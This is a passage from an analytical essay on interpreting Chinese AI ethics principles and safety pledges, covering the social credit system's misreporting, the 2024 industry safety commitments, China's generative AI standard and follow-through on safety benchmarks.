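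Venues are harder to count but may reveal more. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) published their guide to the 2023 review measures in a medical ethics journal, where few people who test language models are likely to see it. An analyst could compare the speakers, reviewers and editorial boards of ethics journals with those of technical safety workshops over several years. A few famous names on both lists would be weak evidence against a division, because a handful of people can link two otherwise separate camps.

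Public disagreement is the least reliable test. An open argument over whether talk of superintelligence diverts money from people whom AI is already harming would be strong evidence that two camps exist and see themselves as such. The 2021 Norms ask people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, which suggests that the expert committee had met both tendencies. But if there is no open argument, it could mean that Chinese researchers agree, that the groups ignore each other, or that they prefer to disagree in private. Interviews with researchers and grant reviewers would help distinguish these explanations.

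## Explaining a text by Chinese culture or by authoritarian rule

Interviewing the drafters of a document is the most direct way to learn why they wrote it, but outside analysts seldom get to do this for a Chinese text. Many instead explain Chinese AI principles either as an expression of Confucian or collectivist values or as a cover for state control. Both explanations are convenient because an analyst can apply them to a document without reading much of it.

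### The best case for each

There is real evidence for the cultural explanation. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry, released the Beijing AI Principles, which refer to a philosophy of "optimising symbiosis". In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the technology adviser Danit Gal (2020) reported that Zeng Yi, one of the drafters, connected the phrase with harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together rather than compete. Zeng thought this especially relevant to relations between humans and machines.

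Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, finds more such language in the expert committee's 2021 Ethical Norms, which call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness" (人机和谐友好) and for self-reflection and self-discipline. Di Toro, who teaches at the University for Foreigners of Siena, also compares a 2022 position paper by China's foreign ministry with the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. The EU guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy". The Chinese paper refers to "people-centered" AI but does not claim that humans rank above everything else. She connects this with Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought.

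In June 2019, a writer for TechNode, an English-language news site about Chinese technology, made a good case for being suspicious of the Beijing AI Principles. The writer thought they "were likely written in good faith" but found them hard to take seriously while the government was running mass surveillance in regions with large ethnic minorities. A Chinese state science fund had supported research on AI models that identify people's ethnicity. Alibaba and Baidu, which had endorsed the principles, were working on "smart cities", which usually include cameras and facial recognition as a key part.

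This is a strong argument that the state won't apply the principles to itself, but a much weaker one about why the drafters wrote them. An analyst who calls the principles a cover needs evidence that somebody meant them to hide something.

Both explanations can also fit almost any text. If a Chinese document promises privacy, a reader who favours the authoritarian explanation can say the promise is just for show, and if it doesn't mention privacy, the same reader can treat the omission as confirmation. A reader who favours culture can attribute the promise to Confucian respect for persons and the omission to collectivism. An explanation should therefore count only if it predicts something that its rival does not.

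### Privacy and the supposedly missing debate

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between East Asia and the West. The researchers, based in Britain and China, drew partly on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions.

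ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues use privacy as one of their main examples. They dispute the assumption, which Western writers often make, that Chinese people value privacy less and that Chinese data rules are therefore laxer. They say such claims are usually very broad, come with little evidence and may be out of date. They point out that China's public security ministry investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 for failing to meet data privacy standards.

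Regulators in a society indifferent to privacy would have little reason to impose such bans, so the bans count against the cultural explanation. They don't count against the control explanation, because the public security ministry also runs the police, and a government that wanted to keep surveillance for itself might well restrict companies. To test the control explanation, an analyst has to look for limits on the state's own use of data. In *Untrustworthy*, Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, describes law enforcement agencies with sweeping investigative powers and minimal external restraints. The control explanation therefore fits the evidence on privacy better than the cultural one does.

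ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disputes are more than misunderstandings. They expect deep disagreements to remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, how closely civilian, private and military work should be integrated, and social policy. They also warn that people may interpret and rank the same principles differently.

The paper's examples show that misunderstandings exist, but it doesn't measure how much of the mistrust they cause. It also cites the overlap between the Beijing AI Principles and foreign principles as a reason for optimism. Zeng, one of the paper's five authors, helped draft the Beijing principles. Anyone can confirm the overlap by comparing the texts, but the paper isn't an outside assessment of what the drafters intended.

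Gal rejected the cruder belief that China had no debate about AI ethics at all. She argued that Chinese principles largely matched those elsewhere, that the discussions had unprecedented government support, and that Chinese institutions were already exploring how the principles fitted their own cultural heritage. Besides the Beijing AI Principles, she described a draft industry pledge, the expert committee's 2019 governance principles, and proposals on AI ethics that the heads of Baidu and Tencent submitted during China's annual political meetings in March 2019.

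Gal's evidence refutes the claim that nobody in China was discussing the subject. It is weaker evidence of open disagreement, because principles record what their drafters could agree on. Government support doesn't settle whether people disagreed openly, since officials can encourage a discussion and still limit what people say in it. The hundreds of journal articles Zhu found are better evidence of a debate.

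### One score for every citizen

The most widespread misreading of Chinese technology policy is that the government gives every citizen a single social credit score. In the popular image, an AI system calculates the score from camera footage, purchases and online comments, and the score determines who may board a train, get a good job or send a child to a good school. Brussee, in *China's social credit score* (2022), quotes claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentary that the system was "the beginning of slavery" and that people whose score fell to 950 would be sent for re-education.

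China does have a social credit system, but specialists found something very different. Daum divides it into three parts:

- Financial credit reporting, which assesses whether people and companies are likely to repay loans, as in many other countries.
- Enforcement of laws and regulations through blacklists, with several agencies punishing the same offender.
- Moral education in honesty and integrity.

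The State Council's 2014 plan for founding the social credit system doesn't mention a social credit score. The system's best-known penalty, a ban on buying plane tickets and other expensive goods, applies essentially only to people on one blacklist, which the courts keep for those who refuse to obey a judgment.

MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, last updated in May 2022, draws on 1,456 national and provincial documents and about 1,000 from cities. It found that 47 institutions were shaping the system, sometimes with conflicting aims, and that companies were the main target. In 28 model cities, just over 700,000 people and companies were on blacklists, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Most had defaulted on court judgments. The technology was often just Excel worksheets or the messaging app WeChat.

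Some cities did give residents scores. Rongcheng started everyone on 1,000 points in 2013, and Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments. Chinese official media criticised many of these pilots, partly for restricting people's legal rights. By 2019 the central authorities had said that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. In 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards. Few people joined such schemes elsewhere, and in Xiamen, for example, only about 5% of residents activated an account.

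The specialists differ on some details. Daum writes that no high-level legal document on social credit mentions such a score, but Brussee found that in late 2016 the State Council proposed to "explore" a system for managing "personal integrity" scores. Outsiders in 2017 therefore had some reason to worry that the pilots might spread. Analysts went wrong when they described a proposal and a few local experiments as a national system.

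Foreigners made a second mistake by confusing Alibaba's Sesame Credit with the government's social credit system, according to MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong* (2022). Sesame Credit was a private scheme that used customer data to judge creditworthiness when most Chinese people had no credit card. China's central bank in fact refused Alibaba a credit licence.

Early corrections didn't always help. In August 2017, TechNode's *China's social credit system* pointed out that China had many systems rather than one, but its opening sentence still described an initiative to rate every citizen.

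### How the error reached AI policy

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that would ban public authorities from using AI to score people's trustworthiness. A note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, gave China's social credit system as an example and described it as already running on AI. But MERICS found that using AI in it was still a distant goal. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who studied the system for the US government, couldn't find a case where data collection had led to a penalty without a human decision.

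Legislators could have learned this during the negotiations. In January 2022, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that critics thought the ban might be aimed at "a phantom". Later that year, Brussee told MIT Technology Review that the EU was "essentially banning thin air".

The image persisted after the negotiations ended. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, says that China "explicitly" inspired the ban and describes the 2014 plan as one to rate every citizen for good behaviour. The Act doesn't mention China, although the debate around it often did. In September 2026 the Ukrainian television channel 2+2 was still telling viewers that the system judges every citizen around the clock.

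A ban based partly on a mistake about China can still do some good in Europe. The final version also covers private companies, and according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act prohibitions February 2025* (2025), it forbids certain scores that rely on data from an unrelated context. European authorities do rank people. For example, Amsterdam used an algorithm to list young people it considered likely to become criminals, and human rights groups say those on the list faced more police stops.

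In 2021 China joined other UNESCO member states in adopting a recommendation on AI ethics that says governments shouldn't use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Germany and Italy had proposed the words on scoring with China in mind. A suspicious analyst would expect China to agree to those words and then ignore them, while an analyst who had read the specialists would expect it to agree because it wasn't doing what they described. China's agreement on scoring therefore doesn't favour either explanation. Its agreement on mass surveillance is more informative, because it was already running large surveillance programmes at the time.

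### What remained to worry about

Social credit is still harmful. Officials use the system to enforce every kind of law, including censorship laws. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a mandatory Mandarin curriculum. During the Covid-19 epidemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. Some public schools refused pupils whose parents were on the debtors' list. Companies that owed small fines were put on the same blacklist as companies that had defaulted on billions.

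Chinese people object to social credit measures too. In a China Youth Daily survey cited by MERICS, 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it. *Debating the Legality of Social Credit Measures in China* (von Blomberg and Ahl, 2024) reviews a body of Chinese legal scholarship on whether the measures are lawful. *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (IANS, November 2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's fear that adding AI to the system could create large-scale surveillance in the future.

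China carries out its more invasive surveillance through separate programmes, such as the camera networks Skynet and Sharp Eyes and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. Brussee argues that the imaginary score draws attention away from these programmes and the people they affect. Daum adds that an exaggerated picture of China can make surveillance at home seem acceptable by comparison.

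Chinese culture and authoritarian rule both explain social credit poorly. Newspapers, lawyers and members of the public protested against it, which is hard to explain if collectivist values led people to accept being scored. The central government also restricted the pilots, when it should have expanded them if it wanted to score everyone's behaviour. A narrower version of the authoritarian explanation fits much better. It holds that officials use whatever administrative tools they have to enforce the state's rules, including repressive ones. If so, we would expect cases like the one in Inner Mongolia even without a secret score.

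### Testing "harmony", 向善 and self-discipline

Di Toro's best philosophical evidence for "harmony" is a line from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, in which the noble person "is in harmony but does not conform" (和而不同). She cites the philosopher Li Chenyang, who thinks harmony is a continuing effort to balance differences and has little to do with obedience. This shows how a Confucian could interpret "human–computer harmony", but not why the committee chose the phrase.

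Di Toro also gives an alternative, political source for the language of harmony, noting in a footnote that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" in 2004 and that harmony remains important in political language, although Xi uses the word less. Harmony (和谐) is also one of the Party's twelve "core socialist values". In the Norms, the expert committee put human–computer harmony close to the call for a "community of common destiny for humanity", one of Xi's favourite diplomatic slogans.

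The foreign ministry's paper leaves out human primacy, but this omission means less than it seems to, because the committee's Norms name humans as "the ultimately responsible entities" and require AI to remain under human control. Di Toro also quotes the scholar Song Bing, who thinks people in China are more relaxed about powerful AI because Chinese philosophy does not place humans above everything else. That claim can be tested, and the many articles Zhu found on human agency and the singularity fit it poorly.

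Two more of Di Toro's examples have plausible modern sources. She sees an allusion to the Confucian philosopher Mencius in 向善 ("towards goodness"), which appears in a 2019 report on AI's ethical risks and in the foreign ministry's paper. But the ministry's 智能向善 is also the normal Chinese for "AI for good", and the United Nations' telecommunications agency had held a summit with that English name since 2017.

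"Self-discipline" (自律) is a standard term for industry self-regulation. Gal describes a draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline from May 2019, written by CAICT with the industry ministry's backing. Its article on self-discipline covers corporate social responsibility, ethics reviews and supervision by the industry. An analyst can explain all of these without Confucianism, although "self-reflection" (自省), which comes just before "self-discipline" in the Norms, is a better candidate for a Confucian reading.

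Zeng's explanation of "optimising symbiosis" is stronger evidence than any of this, because he helped write the text. But it is second-hand, and a drafter presenting a document to foreigners has reason to stress what is distinctively Chinese about it. His explanation also can't settle what "harmony" means in a committee's text, because members may have accepted the word for different reasons.

The three possible sources of such a phrase lead to different expectations:

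| Source | What an analyst should find | Evidence on "harmony" and "symbiosis" |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Drafters explain the idea, and it changes what developers have to do | Zeng explains "symbiosis"; in the Norms, "harmony" appears among general aims |
| Political vocabulary | The phrase appears beside official slogans and changes when they do | The Norms use it near one of Xi's slogans; a count over time would test the rest |
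| Diplomacy | The phrase is more prominent in texts for foreigners | Mixed: the Beijing principles came out in English too, but the Norms address people working on AI in China |

A text's wording can have more than one source. For example, a philosopher on a committee may propose "harmony" sincerely, and an official may accept it because it sounds like Party language.

Drafts and delegates' comments from international negotiations can provide better evidence than finished texts. Di Toro finds that UNESCO's recommendation clearly states respect for all living beings, which reminds her of Buddhism and Daoism. But the expert group behind the recommendation had members from 24 countries, only one of them from China, so we can't tell from the idea alone whether it had a Chinese source. If Chinese delegates proposed "harmonious symbiosis" and gave up something else to keep it, the phrase probably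 mattered to them. If they readily accepted "peaceful" instead, the phrase may have been a diplomatic preference, though negotiators often give up words they believe in to get an agreement.

### When the motive can stay open

For some purposes, an analyst doesn't need to determine the motive behind a text. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Their example is human rights, which Western and Buddhist thinkers justify in quite different ways. They also report an objection from another scholar, Wong, that rules everyone can accept may be too thin to mean anything.

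Suppose a Chinese official and a European official both want an AI system to have a working stop button. The Chinese official may care most about social order and the European official about individual freedom, but engineers can test the same button for both. Their motives start to matter when the system belongs to the police and a citizen wants to stop it.

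## Comparing published promises with rules, tests and conduct

An analyst can check whether a company has built a working stop button without knowing why it promised one. This takes evidence beyond the promise itself, such as a law that requires the button, an inspector who looks for it, or a test in which somebody presses it. Outside readers of Chinese AI pledges have sometimes looked only at the wording, and sometimes checked it against evidence about a different risk.

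### Levels of evidence below a statement

A published statement shows what an organisation is willing to say. Four other kinds of evidence help to show whether anything follows from it.

| Level | Chinese example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Safety commitments by 17 companies, 2024 | Whether anyone acts on it |
| Binding requirement | Duty to register public chatbots, 2023 | Whether anyone checks |
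| Enforcement | CAC campaign against unregistered and badly filtered AI products, 2026 | Whether the products became safer |
| Published test | CAICT's ratings of 15 models, 2025 | Whether the test covers the risk in question |
| Observed conduct | A chatbot's answers, or a company's safety publications | Why it happened and whether it will continue |

The lower rows usually reveal more about practice, but they can't replace the upper ones. A company can do well on a test without being required to keep testing, or have a legal duty to do work that its engineers haven't done. The evidence must also concern the same risk as the promise. If a company promises to stop its models escaping human control, a fine for unlabelled videos doesn't show whether it has kept that promise.

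An analyst can follow China's controls on public chatbots through most of these levels. The 2023 Interim Measures require developers to register public chatbots and image generators. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year, and wrote that the process "resembles a licensing regime". Registration includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

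Regulators also act against companies that ignore the rules. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC announced results in July 2026 for the first phase of a campaign against unregistered models, weak filtering, poisoned training data and missing labels on generated content. Officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content.

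Regulators' totals measure their own activity and don't show how many products had each fault. They are still good evidence that the state enforces its rules on registration and content. They provide much less evidence about frontier AI risk, although the CAC praised MiniMax, a Chinese developer, for blocking users who tried to use AI to write viruses and phishing software.

### Company codes in 2021

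Arcesati's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (MERICS, 2021) described the gap between principle and practice. Baidu, Tencent and the facial recognition company Megvii had all published AI ethics codes with similar language on safety, human oversight, privacy and accountability. Arcesati thought the codes showed good intentions but found that most lacked concrete measures for carrying them out.

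Megvii was one of the few companies that had gone further. It set up an ethics committee to investigate problems and advise the board, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee had changed anything.

Arcesati wrote that the gap was "not unique to China" but was especially wide there. The Party wanted to use AI for surveillance, and the government was a major customer of the companies making the promises. A company could therefore publish a code on fairness and still earn money by selling police forces software that picked out ethnic minorities.

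She also described cases in which pressure on companies worked. In one, users of the face-swapping app ZAO protested about privacy and copyright in August 2019. Regulators quickly ordered its parent company to fix the problems, and soon published rules on labelling such material.

This evidence is about 2021, before China issued most of its specific rules on AI. According to Singer, the 2019 industry pledge that Arcesati discussed later contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. An analyst who had dismissed that pledge as empty would have missed an early sign of regulation. But Megvii was among the companies that promised in December 2024 to set up safety teams, and its earlier committee is a good reason to ask who is on the new team.

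### The commitments of December 2024

The December 2024 pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association that works under the industry ministry's guidance. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek were among the first 17 signatories. In AGORA's English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and a ByteDance subsidiary as "Volcano Engine". Someone who searched it for "DeepSeek" could wrongly conclude that the company hadn't signed.

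The companies made six commitments:

- Appoint a safety leader and a specialist team, set "realistic" risk baselines and manage risks throughout development and use.
- Have experts attack models before release to find their weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming.
- Protect training data, trade secrets and users' privacy.
- Secure the hardware and software on which AI systems run.
- Tell the public what models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry.
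- Do research on frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The signatories mention neither catastrophe nor socialist values. Their closest reference to AI escaping human control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", but that could equally describe a delivery robot that ignores a stop command.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a "strong similarity" between the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024, and the host governments, the UK and the Republic of Korea, published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The organisers also approached Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. Singer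 thought the Chinese pledge revealed "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards.

Singer also noted that the Chinese signatories promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source models, while the Seoul signatories focused on red lines, meaning levels of danger that would oblige a company to act. He suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to signal support for the AI industry.

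The promises on red-teaming differ more than Singer's summary suggests. He wrote that both the Seoul and the Chinese signatories had promised to look for "severe threats". The Seoul signatories promised to test for "severe and novel threats", as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The Chinese signatories promised to red-team their models but didn't say what they would look for. For large models, they gave priority to safety and reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep that promise by checking whether its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether it could help someone make a weapon.

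### Does similar wording show similar concern?

By its own account, CAICT drafted the pledge, working through the alliance. The resemblance to Seoul is therefore evidence first of all that CAICT's drafters knew the foreign text. The companies agreed to sign, but they may have had several reasons:

- They fear the same dangers as the Seoul signatories.
- They want foreign customers and partners to trust them.
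- They want to stay on good terms with the industry ministry.
- They were already doing most of what the pledge asks.

Singer makes a stronger case when he treats the pledge as a possible basis for cooperation, because cooperation doesn't require shared motives. His claim of a consensus needs more evidence, such as research budgets, internal rules or a decision to delay a model that failed a test.

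Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. As of November that year, DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't signed them. This is a reason to be cautious about the convergence he expected, though it doesn't prove that the two companies lacked interest, since they could point to a Chinese pledge.

### Colville's reply and the generative AI standard

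Colville answered Singer in a July 2025 article for the China Media Project. He thought China's new national standard for generative AI services was a better guide to what the signatories meant by 安全, which can mean safety or security. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped draft the standard. Colville pointed out that its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", and that it calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

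His count of ten is correct if parent companies and subsidiaries count as one. The 41 drafting organisations listed in CSET's translation include DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and units of Alibaba and Huawei. China Telecom's AI business, an eleventh signatory, has a sister company on the list. Tencent, Zhipu, SenseTime and ByteDance's subsidiary are not on it. Colville dates the standard to March and attributes it to the CAC, but the market regulator and the standards administration issued it on April 25, 2025.

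The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Types of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy |
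| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Political control clearly matters here. The group of risks on socialist values comes first, and each of its eight risks requires at least 200 filter keywords, while each type of discrimination requires only 100. The test questions are more evenly spread. Every risk in the first two groups requires at least 50, so the minimum is 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on socialist values.

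The label "core socialist values" can mislead in both directions. It covers pornography and incitement to violence, which companies elsewhere filter too, but terms such as "undermining national unity" can be interpreted very broadly. Colville found sample questions that treated Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity and some academic research as potential terrorism. A body that had helped draft the standard also helped write the questions.

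Companies must also keep their models from refusing too many questions. The document calls for at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. The aim is for models to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is a more ambitious form of control than keeping them silent.

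The Chinese text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) puts the question bank in an appendix marked 资料性 ("informative"), although Colville writes that the standard "specifically requires" it. The list of 31 risks is also in an informative appendix, but the main text requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of those risks. The whole standard is recommended, but it supports the registration process, so a company would be unwise to treat it as optional.

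### Does the standard define the pledge?

Colville concluded that the standard was probably "a fair reflection" of what the signatories meant by "AI safety and security". This is plausible. The companies were familiar with the standard, because a technical document with similar requirements had been public since February 2024. They must also complete registration before launching a public chatbot in China. Their safety teams very likely spend some time on political content.

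Colville also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and gave stock praise of government policy instead. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted official ones. Their behaviour fits the standard's first group of risks.

But the two documents differ in scope. The standard covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The pledge also covers AI agents, robots and the release of open-source models. The standard would hardly apply to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally. None of the 31 risks the standard lists is about a system escaping human control.

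The documents also come from different parts of the state. TC260 was responsible for the standard, while CAICT and an alliance under the industry ministry produced the pledge. The word 安全 doesn't necessarily refer to the same risks in both.

Helping to draft a standard is also weak evidence of what a company believes, because companies join drafting committees partly to influence rules that they will have to follow anyway. If an American developer helped write a standard on protecting children from chatbots and later promised to test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks, its work on the standard would not be a good reason to think the promise was about children.

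Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom CSET's translation lists among the standard's main drafters, provides further evidence against Colville's reading. Ding, who summarised an interview with her in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, reports that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. It relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government. If so, the red-teaming in the pledge can't simply restate a legal duty on frontier risk.

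CAICT itself provides better evidence for Colville. It describes the alliance's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for models, as covering content security, data security and the ethics of science and technology. So CAICT, which drafted the pledge, does count content control as part of 安全. But the benchmark's first edition also tested models for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which sound much closer to Western fears of rogue AI.

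The signatories seem to have promised safety work in a broad sense that probably includes political content. Neither Singer's comparison nor Colville's shows how the signatories divide their effort between political content and frontier risk.

### What the companies did next

The companies' later conduct is better evidence of what the pledge meant to them. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, seven months after the first signatures. They described safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. By January 2026, when CAICT's report came out, the pledge had 22 signatories.

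That is more follow-through than a purely symbolic pledge would need, but it is still fairly thin, because one practice from each company for each of the six commitments would have made 108 entries. The companies described their own work, and CAICT says testing could help ensure that such disclosures are true. To settle the argument between Singer and Colville, an analyst should read the 43 entries and record which risk each addresses.

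A longer text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), appeared the same month. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CAICT's announcement highlighted two additions to the pledge, on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, and the new text does include a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. The announcement didn't mention that the new text had dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. An analyst who read only the announcement would think that the commitments on frontier risk had simply grown.

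The framework's Chinese and English versions also differ. In the Chinese, self-discipline is key to gaining 社会信任, "the trust of society", whereas the English refers to the trust of "the international community". A suspicious reader could quote the English as proof that the commitments are meant for foreigners, but the Chinese supports that reading much less.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commented that the framework was a plan for future work that companies hadn't yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge. The framework partly supports this objection, because it presents the network's members as making the commitments, and the announcement names CAICT, Tsinghua University and other institutions rather than a list of companies.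 A missing signature is weak evidence of a company's position unless the company is known to have had a chance to sign.

Elmgren and colleagues were more careful than Singer was in January about what the pledges proved. They called compliance a key indicator and found that Chinese institutions had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale dangers.

### Ding's search for follow-through

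In mid-2025 Ding checked whether Chinese organisations were still running three sets of safety tests that had attracted attention at their launch. He published the results in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*:

| Benchmark | Launch | What Ding found |
|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | September 2023 | No new posts on the group's website; last update to its code page in January 2024 |
| Flames, by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | Last update in December 2023; results unchanged since |
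| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark | April 2024 | New results every quarter, but apparently on fewer subjects |

CAICT was the clear exception. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media against various attacks. But the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. This looked like a retreat from the questions a year earlier about power and hostility to humanity.

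Ding concluded that follow-through was lacking, but he thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh and said he might have missed something. He had already found a separate security benchmark from the SuperCLUE group and a police research institute. He also noted that developers could run some of the tests themselves, or might come to rely on foreign ones.

In 2026 he corrected himself. While translating a CAICT report from November 2025, he found that the institute had published tests of 15 models in July 2025. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu's GLM series. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

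These were detailed assessments of models that write code, and Ding wrote that he had been wrong to think the benchmark's scope had shrunk. He may have been a little hard on himself, because the results came out the same summer as his first check and may not have been available when he looked. Even so, he had assumed that CAICT had changed what it was doing because he couldn't find some of its work.

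The institute put 11 of the 15 models in its two highest risk categories, a harsher result than one would expect if it only wanted to make Chinese companies look good. But most of the report's results are anonymous, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model, and outsiders can't check whether a particular company fixed its faults.

CAICT also reported a 200% rise in harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model when testers tried to provoke it. Taken literally, that figure means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would be very different from a rise from 20% to 60%.

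Ding's correction doesn't answer everything he had asked. Tests of code models don't test for "appeal for power", so CAICT may still have done less on that subject than in 2024. CAICT says its updated benchmark includes a "frontier" category, which an analyst could check for tests of "appeal for power". It also invited companies to register models for a new round of testing in June and July 2026 and promised to publish the results.

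The Flames benchmark shows even more clearly why following a single project can mislead. Shanghai AI Lab had not updated the benchmark's page since 2023, but in July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues considered this a significant step forward. An analyst who looked only at the Flames page might have concluded that the laboratory had lost interest in safety, when it had moved on to work that bore more directly on frontier risk.

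### How much a failed search proves

Finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to find what exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an institute is still testing models. If a search would find existing tests 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 29%. If a search would find them 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 5%.

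Chinese tests and standards are often hard to find. In a survey of translated standards, CSET (2025) reported that China's standards body had begun delaying publication of full texts, often for months. China finalised two related standards in April 2025, one on training data and one on labelling data, but by December 19 CSET had not found the full text of either. An analyst who counted only standards with available full texts would have left out two that China had already adopted.

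"CAICT stopped testing for X" is therefore a much stronger claim than "I found no tests for X on CAICT's website in June". An analyst making the weaker claim should list the Chinese search terms and the places searched, so that others know where to look next, and should ask the institute directly where possible. Ding's public correction was useful in the same way, because readers could see exactly which part of his earlier conclusion was wrong.

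### What a weak safeguard shows about regulation

Outside testers, including the China Media Project, have found weak safeguards in some Chinese models. Colville asked why China, which is so fixated on regulating AI, lags behind the much less regulated United States on such a basic safety problem.

This may be partly because Chinese regulators have aimed their rules at other problems. A model could meet the 90% threshold for acceptable answers and still give dangerous help in some of the rest. The standard's 31 risks include promoting terrorism and harming people's health, so regulators could count such an answer as a failure. But the standard has no separate category for help with weapons, and a company preparing for registration has good reason to concentrate on the categories the standard lists.

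Companies may also fail to follow an adequate rule. CSET doubted that they would all follow the standards while racing to release new models. Or a company may protect its own chatbot with filters that aren't included when somebody downloads the model.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a test of the model alone can't distinguish them. An analyst would need to test both the registered service and the downloadable model, and compare the results with what the rules require. Tests before and after a rule took effect would be better still.

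A weak safeguard is strong evidence that regulation hasn't removed a particular danger, but weaker evidence that officials were insincere. The contrast with Colville's question about Uyghur programmes is more revealing. If developers reliably control models' political answers but not their dangerous ones, they have probably put more work into what the state checks. But political answers may be easier to control, so the contrast wouldn't show that officials don't care about the risk from dangerous ones.

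### The same standard for everyone

Analysts should judge non-Chinese companies' promises in the same way. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight companies' records on the Seoul commitments in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

| Company | Signed? | Safety framework, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
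| Anthropic, xAI | Yes | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI, Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Published, with implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | Yes | Published, but extent of implementation unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No | Not applicable |

The best ratings rely on what Anthropic and xAI told the institute in a survey. The evidence for the practices Chinese companies disclosed in July 2025 is roughly as strong. An analyst who dismisses the Chinese disclosures because companies wrote them has the same reason to doubt Anthropic's and xAI's answers.

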